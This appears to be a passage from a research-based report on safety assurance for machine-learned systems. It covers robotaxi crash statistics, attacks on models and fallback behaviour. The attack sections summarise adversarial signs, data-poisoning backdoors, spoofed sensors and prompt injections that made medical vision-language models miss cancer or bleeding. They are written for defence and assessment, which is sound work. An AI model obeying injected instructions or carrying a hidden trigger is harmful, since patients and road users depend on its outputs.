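People and companies report crashes differently, so their crash rates can't be compared directly. Waymo counts its own crashes from federally required reports, regardless of who was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage from the same areas, excluding freeways. Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human figure to compensate. It also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) used the same weighting for an earlier set of miles.

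| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The first row corresponds to about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Removing the allowance for unreported crashes would lower the human rate to about 2.6, but the reduction would still be about 74%. The airbag comparison, which uses no such allowance, also shows 82% fewer crashes.

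### What independent researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles with human driving. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than for human drivers.

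Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, but their results leave more doubt about the size of the difference. They put the human rate there at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71. Some of the gap comes from the allowance for unreported crashes, and some from the extra weight Waymo gives to busy neighbourhoods. The two studies also cover different years and define the area differently. The size of the reduction therefore depends on which human drivers Waymo's cars are compared with.

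About half of the cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. This may be a benefit of driverless taxis, but it isn't evidence of better driving. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider this average a legitimate benchmark, but warn that beating it does not by itself make a car "safe".

The study still relies on Waymo for its mileage data. No national rule requires companies to publish how far their driverless cars travel, and the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but he considers the current data too poor to monitor a large expansion.

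### Deaths are still too rare to compare

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. It counts them among crashes that caused serious injury or worse. Its cars had about three such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. That is encouraging, but a car could avoid most ordinary crashes and still have a rare fault that causes deaths.

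The choice of benchmark matters even more for fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash in 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about one over that distance. In their data, human drivers are involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which would mean about six over Waymo's full distance of roughly 270 million miles. At that rate, a record of zero would be strong evidence that Waymo's fleet is safer than human drivers. If the right rate for the streets Waymo uses were 1 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about 2.7, and a fleet no safer than they are would still have a 7% chance of recording none.

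A record without deaths over this distance would also be too short to show that a system meets the stricter safety targets in the tables. At 20 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles takes about 13.6 million hours. By the rule of three, that many hours without a death would support an upper limit of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, roughly the rate for human drivers. As a rate of dangerous failure, that limit would fall within SIL 2.

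### Many versions, a few cities and one shared flaw

The rule of three assumes one unchanging system, but the software in Waymo's cars changed many times during those miles. Waymo combines all its releases because splitting the data would leave too few crashes to compare. To decide whether a new release is safe enough, it relies on a safety case and a set of tests that the release must pass, not on the crash record.

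Engineers can carry some confidence over to a new version if they have reason to think it is no worse than the old one. If they are 95% sure that the old version met its target and 90% sure that an update did no harm, they can be at least 85% sure that the new version meets the target. After five such updates with no new evidence, this lower bound falls to 45%. Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to such updates, and also to moving an unchanged car to a different environment.

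The record covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas with hardly any snow. Even among those areas, the reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. A regulator in Oslo could infer little from either figure about safety on winter roads.

Cars running the same model also share its flaws, so their failures are not independent. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and has a flaw that appears only in an unusual kind of storm, which comes once every ten years on average and causes 100 cars to crash. The long-run average is 10 crashes a year, but the fleet has a 61% chance of going five years without any. After those 500 million miles without a crash, the rule of three would put the rate below 0.6 crashes per 100 million miles, about a seventeenth of the true rate. Evidence about this flaw depends on how many such storms the fleet has driven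 through, which can't be read from its total mileage.

Statisticians can model some dependence between test runs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for the chance that a system that has just failed will fail again on its next run. This helps when failures follow one another in a test log, but it can't account for an event, such as a storm, that hasn't happened yet.

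### Simulated miles and near misses

Self-driving cars can be tested over far more miles in simulation than on the road. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 2011 that cheap computing makes very long tests feasible, but that the main doubts then concern the test equipment and the program that judges whether each answer is correct. If there is a 5% chance that a simulator leaves out something dangerous, such as glare on a wet road, no number of simulated miles can raise confidence in the real car above 95%.

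Replaying real crashes avoids some of this doubt. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the set contained only crashes that people had caused, and a learned model may also cause kinds of crashes that no human driver has.

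Near misses are another source of data. If one in 1,000 leads to a crash, a company could learn about crashes from events that are 1,000 times as common. But an update to the system may change that ratio. If it halves the number of near misses and makes each one three times as likely to end in a crash, crashes rise by 50% even though a chart of near misses shows an improvement.

Zhao and colleagues reject a similar argument based on disengagements, the occasions when a human test driver takes over. They consider a downward trend in disengagements useful for planning tests but not for safety claims. The number can fall because the car improved, its routes became easier, or the drivers trusted it more.

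Near misses are also hard to label. A monitor that brakes in time can seem to have raised a false alarm, just as patients helped by early treatment can seem never to have needed it. Somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, which raises the same doubts about simulation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that makes 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two missed hazards. A log that recorded only "four errors" would not show which ones were dangerous. The paper found that conclusions from such coarse records can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

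### Five pedestrians out of 22

Averages can hide a dangerous condition, such as glare in the runway example. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose keeping a separate estimate for each situation, such as rain at night. The model can run in "shadow mode", making predictions without controlling anything. Each correct or incorrect prediction updates the estimate for that situation. The method then weights the estimates by how often each situation arises.

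The test of CUBICS used a network that finds people in driving images. The network found 65% of 24,650 labelled people, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. CUBICS starts each estimate with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so its estimated detection rate in those conditions is (5 + 1)/(22 + 2) = 25%. It also reports an uncertainty of 2/(22 + 2), or about 8%, compared with 0.05% for clear days, which had 4,242 labelled people. An engineer can use these figures to decide where to collect more data or where the system shouldn't operate.

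However, estimating the failure rate separately for each situation requires more evidence. If foggy dawns make up one hour in 1,000, showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour in those conditions takes 3 million hours of foggy dawns, or about 3 billion hours of driving. Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that the number of situations grows rapidly with each added condition, that old results count as much as new ones even if the model has drifted, and that the method cannot assess situations that nobody defined. They tested one component on stored images, so the results don't show the effect on crash rates. CUBICS helps engineers find gaps in their evidence, but they still have to gather the missing evidence.

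### A reactor that trips once a year

How soon a service record becomes useful depends on exposure, and the differences between industries are enormous. The figures below assume a single design with no failures:

| System | Assumed exposure in a year | Target | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin controller with a million users | 8.8 billion hours | 10⁻⁹ per hour | 4 months |
| Driverless taxis | 200 million miles | Human death rate | 1.4 years |
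| 1,000 airliners | 3 million hours | 10⁻⁹ per hour | 1,000 years |
| 440 reactors, one trip each | 440 demands | 10⁻⁷ per demand | 68,000 years |

The insulin controller accumulates operating hours fastest, but its maker may not learn about every failure. People with diabetes can have dangerously low glucose for many reasons, and a user who recovers at home may never report it, so a lack of reports, even from a million users, is weak evidence of safety if nobody asks them.

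The last row is optimistic for reactors, because the world's roughly 440 reactors use many designs and operators can't combine their records. The target does match actual requirements, however. Littlewood and Strigini give 10⁻⁷ failures per demand as the requirement for the protection system at Sizewell B in England, and 10⁻⁹ for a later design that Britain was considering in 2011.

Reactor protection is easier to test than flight control because it rarely has to act. Butler and Finelli showed that fast testing becomes practical for such systems. Running a protection system through 30 million simulated emergencies, at one minute each, takes 57 years of computing, which 1,000 computers can finish in three weeks. Testers can easily check the answers for a rule such as "trip above this temperature". If a learned model is meant to detect a subtle pattern that no rule describes, they need another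 way to know the right answer in each of the 30 million tests. They also need to simulate emergencies that have never happened.

In such cases, Littlewood and Strigini saw few honest choices. An operator can run the system with limited confidence in its safety, do without it, or ask society to accept a weaker safety target, at least for the first years. They regarded the last choice as a political decision about acceptable risk, and they thought engineers should not disguise it by claiming more than their tests can prove.

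## Does a safety argument hold when someone attacks the model?

The failure rates in the previous section assume that a system receives inputs by chance, in roughly the proportions of normal use. An attacker chooses the inputs, and so can trigger an error that would otherwise occur once in a thousand years at any time, and more than once.

### Twelve pictures of one sign

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) makes this assumption explicit. Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, analyses a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A neural network processes 12 images of the sign, and the system accepts that the sign is there if the network detects it in at least six. Pai defines the network's failure probability as the share of wrong answers in an endless series of random inputs, drawn as they would occur in service. If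 the network misses the sign in 10% of images, and the misses are independent, it misses seven or more of the 12 about once in 20,000 approaches, which is within the target of 1 in 5,000.

Now suppose that somebody alters the sign so that the network misses it in 90% of images. The warning then fails 99.95% of the time. Using 12 images protects against random misses because detections usually outnumber misses, but here every image shows the same altered sign. If a vandal altered one sign in 1,000 this way, the overall failure rate would be about 20 times the calculated one, and testing on ordinary signs would not reveal it.

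An attacker who has found one error can reuse it, because a frozen model gives the same answer to the same input.

A model that rarely makes errors can still be vulnerable to attack. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other, in 500 dimensions. It made no mistakes on 20 million random points, so by the rule of three its error rate was probably below 1 in 6 million. But when the researchers deliberately searched for errors, they found them at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

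They also proved a limit that applies to any model on this task. If a model gets a fraction *μ* of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

*z*(1 − *μ*) / √*n*

where *n* is the number of dimensions and *z*(*q*) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *q*. With 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 gives a distance of 0.14, and 1 in a billion gives 0.27. Making the model a million times more reliable therefore only about doubles the distance an attacker has to cover.

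Spheres are much simpler than photographs. A simpler network with enough training data made no errors on them, so an attacker had none to find, but nobody expects a pedestrian detector to become error-free.

### What an attacker can change

The American standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks partly by what the attacker controls. For a safety system, four kinds matter most:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Example |
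|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | What a finished model receives | An altered road sign |
| Poisoning | The data a model learns from | False records in a hospital's training data |
| False sensor reading | A measurement that the model or its monitor uses | A distance that is 10 metres too long |
| Prompt injection | Text or images that a language model treats as instructions | A hidden note in a medical scan |

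Poisoning is hard to detect because it can leave a backdoor, meaning the model works normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Ordinary test images don't contain the trigger, so the model passes. Comparing the old and new versions won't reveal the backdoor either. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* summarises laboratory studies in which attacks on image models succeeded 70% to 95% of the time with only 100 to 500 poisoned images in training sets of 10,000 to a million. Many of the studies used standard collections of everyday pictures, so the figures may not apply to hospitals.

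Data poisoning is a particular problem for models that change after approval. An attacker has one chance to poison the data for a frozen model, one chance a year for a model that is retrained annually, and one chance a night for a model that learns continually through nightly updates. With nightly updates, probably nobody checks the new data before the model learns from it.

False sensor readings mainly threaten the runtime monitor. The braking monitor described earlier had to intervene 23.8 metres from an obstacle. If an attacker makes the distance sensor read 10 metres too long, the monitor intervenes at 13.8 metres, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 35 km/h. The designers may have allowed for an error of half a metre, but they had no reason to expect an error of ten metres. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on learned control of mobile phone networks,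 reports that every guarantee of this kind found in its search assumes the monitor's error is either zero or random.

The monitor's safety argument holds up much better if the attacker can reach only the model. The proof assumes only that the model's commands stay within an acceleration limit, so it covers commands an attacker chose as well as the model's own mistakes. Containment is the only one of the four views whose main argument doesn't depend on how often the model is wrong.

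### Altered signs in front of real cars

Researchers have been fooling sign detectors, mostly ones from universities, with altered stop signs since about 2017. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such attacks work on cars that people can buy. They put altered stop and speed limit signs in front of four popular car models, without any knowledge of the cars' software, and tried 30 combinations of car, sign and published attack.

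The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

Wang and colleagues think one reason is that once a car has recognised a sign, it remembers the sign until it has driven past. An attacker who wants to hide the sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, the sign stays hidden for the whole approach only about 12% of the time.

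The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to recognise a sign that isn't there. If a fake sign has a 10% chance of fooling the detector at each moment, the car will accept it in 88% of approaches. The road tests covered only hidden signs, so the 6.67% figure does not apply to fake ones.

### Ultrasound scans and surgical videos

In medicine, researchers have mostly altered digital files. In *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon (2026) trained a model to outline lumps in the thyroid gland and attacked it on scans of 31 lumps. They scored each outline from 0 (no overlap with the radiologists' outline) to 1 (a perfect match). An attack designed for ultrasound lowered the average score from 0.76 to 0.47, although the altered scans looked much like the originals. A generic attack with the same number of attempts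 lowered it by only 0.01.

Dietrich and McShannon's simulated attacker couldn't see inside the model but did know the correct outline, so a real attacker might not push the score as low as 0.47. The best of three defences raised the score to 0.57, but this attacker did not adapt to the defences. An attacker who knew about them might do more damage.

Other experiments have produced larger losses of accuracy. A review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, cites accuracy that fell to 25.6% for CT scans, 23.9% for mammograms and 6.4% for MRI after changes of 0.004 per pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is about one step on a 256-step scale. Tampering could also start before the image is digitized. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* lists microscope slide holders and coverslips among the possible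 entry points.

Prompt injection requires less mathematics because the attacker only has to write an instruction. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) reports 594 such attacks on four general-purpose models that were describing images of cancer. The attacks made the models overlook the cancer in 33% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. Adding a second copy of each model, instructed to look for malicious content, did not help three of the four.

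Developers have since replaced those models. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested somewhat newer ones on 100 surgical video clips. The best model's accuracy fell from 80% to 45% when the attack was in the text, and to 50% when a misleading label stayed on screen for the whole clip. In clips that showed bleeding, a label denying the bleeding reduced the same model's accuracy from 100% to 77%. These were also digital experiments, and no surgeon acted on the answers.

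### Forecasts for the grid

Much of the research on electricity concerns forecasts, because operators use them to decide which power stations to run. *Mind the Intention* (2026) describes earlier studies in which false data distorted demand forecasts and raised the cost of running the system, and extends this work to backdoors. These studies generally measure an attack's success by forecast error or extra cost, so they don't report a figure equivalent to the 6.67% for cars.

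*Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) examined attacks on the electricity price forecasts that factories use to shift consumption to cheaper hours. Stronger attacks caused larger forecast errors but were easier to notice. The researchers estimated that attacks could go unnoticed up to a strength of 0.1, on a scale where 1 was extreme. Checking for implausible data may therefore limit the damage, but can't prevent all of it.

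*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) considers how a manipulated demand forecast could disrupt efforts to reconnect customers after a blackout. Suppose a line can carry 10 megawatts, and the false forecast puts a district's demand at 8 megawatts when it is really 12. The operator reconnects the district, the line overloads, and a relay disconnects it again. The customers stay without power, but the line is unharmed because the relay measures the current and doesn't use the forecast. This supports keeping learned models out of the final safeguard.

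### What a robustness certificate proves

Most defences have not been proven to work. They stop known attacks, but researchers have later defeated many of them with stronger ones. NIST warns that current defences could fail in the same way.

A model is robust within a distance *e* of an input if it gives the same answer for every input no further than *e* away. A certificate is a proof that the model is robust in this way around one particular input. Engineers usually measure the distance between two images by squaring the difference in each pixel value, adding the squares and taking the square root.

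The exact verifiers described earlier struggle to prove this for large networks. Randomised smoothing works for a network of any size. The computer makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer stays the same for any change smaller than

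*R* = (*s*/2) (*z*(*p*A) − *z*(*p*B))

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the noise, and *z* is the same function as before. The probability that the network gives the most common answer to a noisy copy is at least *p*A, and the probability of any other single answer is at most *p*B. With *s* = 0.25, *p*A = 0.99 and *p*B = 0.01, *R* is 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 0.58. The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the answers.

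A distance of 0.58 is small for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. An attacker who changes all of them equally can change each by only 0.0015 within that distance, less than half a step on a 256-step scale. Glare that brightens the whole image by 10 steps moves it by about 15, or 26 times the certified distance. A sticker that covers 5% of the image and changes the colours there by 100 steps moves it by 34, or nearly 60 times the certified distance.

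Such a certificate is therefore most useful against someone who makes slight changes to a file, such as a medical scan, and nearly useless against someone who uses a sticker. Other certificates exist for stickers of limited size and for changes in brightness, but each covers only one kind of change. A certificate also proves only that the model's answer stays the same, not that the answer is correct.

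Certified accuracy counts the test images for which the answer is both correct and robust within a chosen distance. Cohen and colleagues measured it on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories:

| Distance | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A network of this type gets about 76% right without smoothing, so smoothing also lowers ordinary accuracy. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues raised certified accuracy to 71% at a distance of 0.5 by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification. A detector that only has to distinguish "pedestrian" from "no pedestrian" might do better. But certified accuracy is an average over test images, and an attacker who can choose the image will choose one of the other 29%.

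Smoothing also takes time, which *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls its main weakness. By the rule of three, the network has to give the same answer to about 300 noisy copies of an image before an engineer can be 95% confident that *p*A is at least 0.99. For a camera that takes ten images a second, the network would have to run 3,000 times a second.

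### Triton

Attackers can also target the equipment meant to limit the harm. In August 2017 a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shut down unexpectedly. Investigators found malware, later named Triton, in the controllers of its safety system. The attackers had gained access to a computer that engineers used to program the controllers, and had loaded their own code. The outputs of redundant processors in the controllers then no longer matched, so the controllers went to their safe state. In 2022 American prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute over the attack.

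The fail-safe design worked and also exposed the intruders. But if their code had run without that fault, they could have disabled the protection and then made the process dangerous.

The attack didn't involve a learned model, so excluding such models from safety functions doesn't keep attackers out. Simple logic is easy to test completely, but the tests no longer apply once somebody has replaced the program. The earlier calculation for the furnace doesn't hold either, because an attacker who controls both the model and the protection can make them fail at the same time. Equipment without software is harder to defeat remotely, so operators may want to keep a mechanical relief valve even if the electronic protection already meets the target.

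### Making a system stop

An attacker who only wants disruption can trigger a fail-safe without disabling it. In August 2023, unauthorised radio signals activated the emergency brakes of about 20 trains in north-western Poland. Nobody was hurt, and the trains stopped as designed. The same summer, protesters in San Francisco repeatedly immobilised driverless taxis with traffic cones.

The cautious settings that protect against accidents often make it easier for an attacker to force an unnecessary stop. If either of two channels can stop a machine, an attacker has to fool only one, whereas a majority vote among three channels would require fooling two. Similarly, a vehicle monitor with wide margins for rain and sensor error will brake in response to a smaller deception than one with narrow margins.

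Forced shutdowns become dangerous when many machines stop together. Suppose 600,000 home batteries are each supplying 5 kilowatts to the grid, and a false signal sends them all to their safe state at once. The grid loses 3,000 megawatts, which is the largest sudden loss that continental Europe's reserves can normally cover. Any further loss could lead to load shedding.

Repeated false trips, whatever their cause, can also lead staff to bypass the protection. An attacker then no longer needs to break into it.

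### Are there easier ways to attack?

A sceptic could still doubt that attacks on models deserve much of a safety budget, because there are few documented cases of anyone harming people by deceiving a deployed model. The attackers in Saudi Arabia and Ukraine broke into ordinary computers. Most of the published attacks on road signs failed against real cars, and the generic attack on the ultrasound model had almost no effect.

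*CT-GAN* (2019), an older study of hospital scans, also supports the sceptic. It demonstrated software that adds lung tumours to CT scans or removes them, and its researchers tested a way into a real hospital's network. According to *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021), three radiologists misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added tumours and 87% of those with tumours removed, even after they had learned about the tampering. An attacker who can alter scans this way doesn't need an adversarial input, because the false scan deceives the doctors as well. A digital signature on each scan would protect the hospital better than a more robust model would.

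The small number of known attacks is weak evidence that the risk is low. A car that misses an altered sign may leave the same log as one that misses a dirty sign, so an attack can look like an ordinary error. Attackers have also had few targets, because regulators have kept learned models out of most safety functions. And an attack that works every time on one car model, as two of the 30 attacks did, may work on every car with the same software.

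The sceptic's case therefore depends on who can change the model's inputs. The sceptic is probably right about a furnace model that reads only its own wired sensors, because anyone who can change those readings can usually do something worse more directly. But a car's camera films whatever people put beside the road, and a hospital's language model may read documents from outside. An attacker can change these inputs without breaking into anything, so the owner can't rely on ordinary security alone.

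### Who is responsible for the altered sign?

Industry has separate standards for accidents and attacks. IEC 61508 covers dangerous failures. Under its 2010 edition, developers should analyse security threats if malicious action is reasonably foreseeable. The edition refers them to IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems.

IEC 62443 divides a plant into zones and controls the connections between them. For the furnace, the protection system would have its own zone, with very limited access from the zone that contains the model. CISA similarly recommends that the plant push data out to the AI model, so that the model's connection doesn't become a permanent way into the plant.

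The series also defines four security levels according to the type of attacker. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 against skilled, well-funded and highly motivated attackers. These levels look like SILs but, unlike SILs, have no failure rates attached, so nobody can multiply the two to calculate how often an attack will cause an accident.

An altered road sign can fall between these standards. A security assessor would find a genuine camera, intact data and no intruder in the network. A safety assessor would find that no component has failed and the detector meets its required error rate on ordinary signs. ISO 21448 covers hazards in cars that arise without any fault, but it leaves deliberate attacks to the carmakers' security standard, which concentrates on the car's own electronics. The draft aviation standard for learned models excludes information security.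 CISA notes that international AI standards mostly suit office systems rather than industrial plants. The EU's AI Act covers attacks like the altered sign, but it doesn't specify how much resistance is enough.

A safety case can combine the two kinds of evidence if it describes the assumed attacker. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, notes that attack success rates mean little without such a description, and that rates for different kinds of attack are not comparable. For example, a carmaker might claim that a person with printed stickers and no access to the software cannot hide a stop sign from a car for its whole approach. Wang and colleagues' road tests would be relevant to that claim, but not to one about an attacker who has a copy of the model.

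Safety and security teams also have different needs when a system has to change. A security team wants to close a newly discovered weakness within days, but the safety evidence covers only the version that the certifier approved. If researchers publish a sticker that defeats a frozen detector, every car with that detector remains vulnerable until the maker trains, tests and gains approval for a new one. A change plan approved in advance could shorten the wait if it covers attacks. Until then, the maker can restrict where the system operates or switch it off, as long as the driver or the rest of the car can manage without it.

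## Is there a safe fallback: stopping, a simpler controller or a person?

Switching off a model that has failed or is under attack helps only if something else can take over safely. The usual options are stopping, handing control to a simpler controller and asking a person. Each has sometimes worked in service and sometimes made things worse.

### Waiting for an answer at a dark traffic light

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits at the intersection until the worker replies.

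Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars handled dark traffic signals from noon without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation began to far exceed the usual number, and answers slowed. At 5:55 pm, the company suspended its service and sped up efforts to park the cars or call them back. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help, although Waymo notes that ordinary congestion caused some of these.

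More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the other cases, people had to retrieve the car, which happened at least 63 times according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA. It also reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including one at the substation. SFCTA reports over 1,500 stalled taxis, but it appears to have counted stops rather than cars, since far fewer cars were in the area.

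Waymo introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, as a precaution against entering an intersection at the wrong moment. The design relied on somebody answering quickly and on the car being able to wait harmlessly in the road until then. Both assumptions are reasonable when one car sends a request at a time. If ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 20 a minute. When 25 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes.

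Smith also points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some waiting robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system handles each car separately. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. This may be plenty on a normal day, when few cars need help at once.

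In Axios's *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said the blackout was "not an edge case", because California often loses power. Several experts suspected at the time that the cars had lost their mobile connection, but Waymo blames the backlog, which is in some ways more worrying. Smith notes that if the outage had taken down all wireless communication, the cars could not have received remote help. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

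Waymo now has an alert for sudden surges in confirmation requests and can mark a region as being without power, so that its cars there ask for confirmation less often. This should prevent the same backlog, but it also removes some of the human checks. Even if none of the 7,000 crossings was dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,300 (by the rule of three, at 95% confidence). A person had confirmed some of those crossings, so the rate without confirmation could be higher.

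### A car that should have stayed where it was

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had the opposite problem on 2 October 2023. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from the reports of investigators Cruise had hired. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. One twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

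Pulling over after a collision was a safety feature. The software either kept the car still or moved it out of the traffic lane, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software misclassified the crash as a side impact and so pulled the car over. The design relied on the car correctly detecting what it had hit and where that person or object was now. The woman's legs were visible to one of its cameras throughout, but the software did not identify them as a person's.

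A much simpler check probably limited her injuries. Her body was resisting the car's motion, which made one wheel spin. The software detected the slip and stopped the car, although it did not recognise that anyone was underneath. Without this check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but they did not help because the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them.

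Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo's fleet was driving more than four million miles a week in February 2026. A fleet of that size with the same fault could expect such a collision every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

The two cases seem to call for opposite designs, because Waymo's cars in San Francisco needed to clear the road without waiting for a person, while Cruise's car needed to wait for the pedestrian's safety. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier incidents, in which stalled Cruise cars had blocked traffic, may have pushed the company towards moving quickly. A car could meet both needs by staying put after any collision until a person has looked at the scene, and otherwise leaving the lane. Minor bumps would then block traffic for a minute or so. This rule could still fail in an earthquake,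 when many cars might detect an impact at once and all wait for the same remote staff.

### Slowing down, swerving and closed lanes

Some responses, such as slowing down, fall between carrying on and stopping. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this as a defect, because a car that enters deep water can lose control. Slowing down is a sensible response to uncertainty about an object ahead, since it gives the car more time to identify it, but it does little good if the car then enters the water.

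Freeways are harder, because stopping in a fast lane is dangerous and so is swerving out of it. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes closed for construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that either put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. Changing lanes to avoid a hazard works only if the other lane is open, and software that doesn't recognise that cones mark a closure can mistake an empty closed lane for the safest option.

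Waymo paused its freeway service, updated the software and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. Among other changes, the update made its cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. On 5 November three cars entered another closure, on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

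California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" from their repeated entries into active construction zones (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Nobody was hurt in the Highway 101 incident, and Waymo's overall injury record, covered in an earlier section, is much better than that of human drivers. But that record is weak evidence of how safe the cars are for road workers, because the cars seldom meet them.

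The freeway ban is itself a fairly good fallback, because the cars can still use surface streets and the main drawback is longer trips. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo will keep testing on freeways with a trained person in the car. While it developed a permanent remedy for floods, Waymo similarly kept its cars away from roads and weather where deep water was likely. Restrictions like these work before a trip starts, when the car has many more safe options than it has in the middle of a flooded road.

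### When a simpler controller takes over

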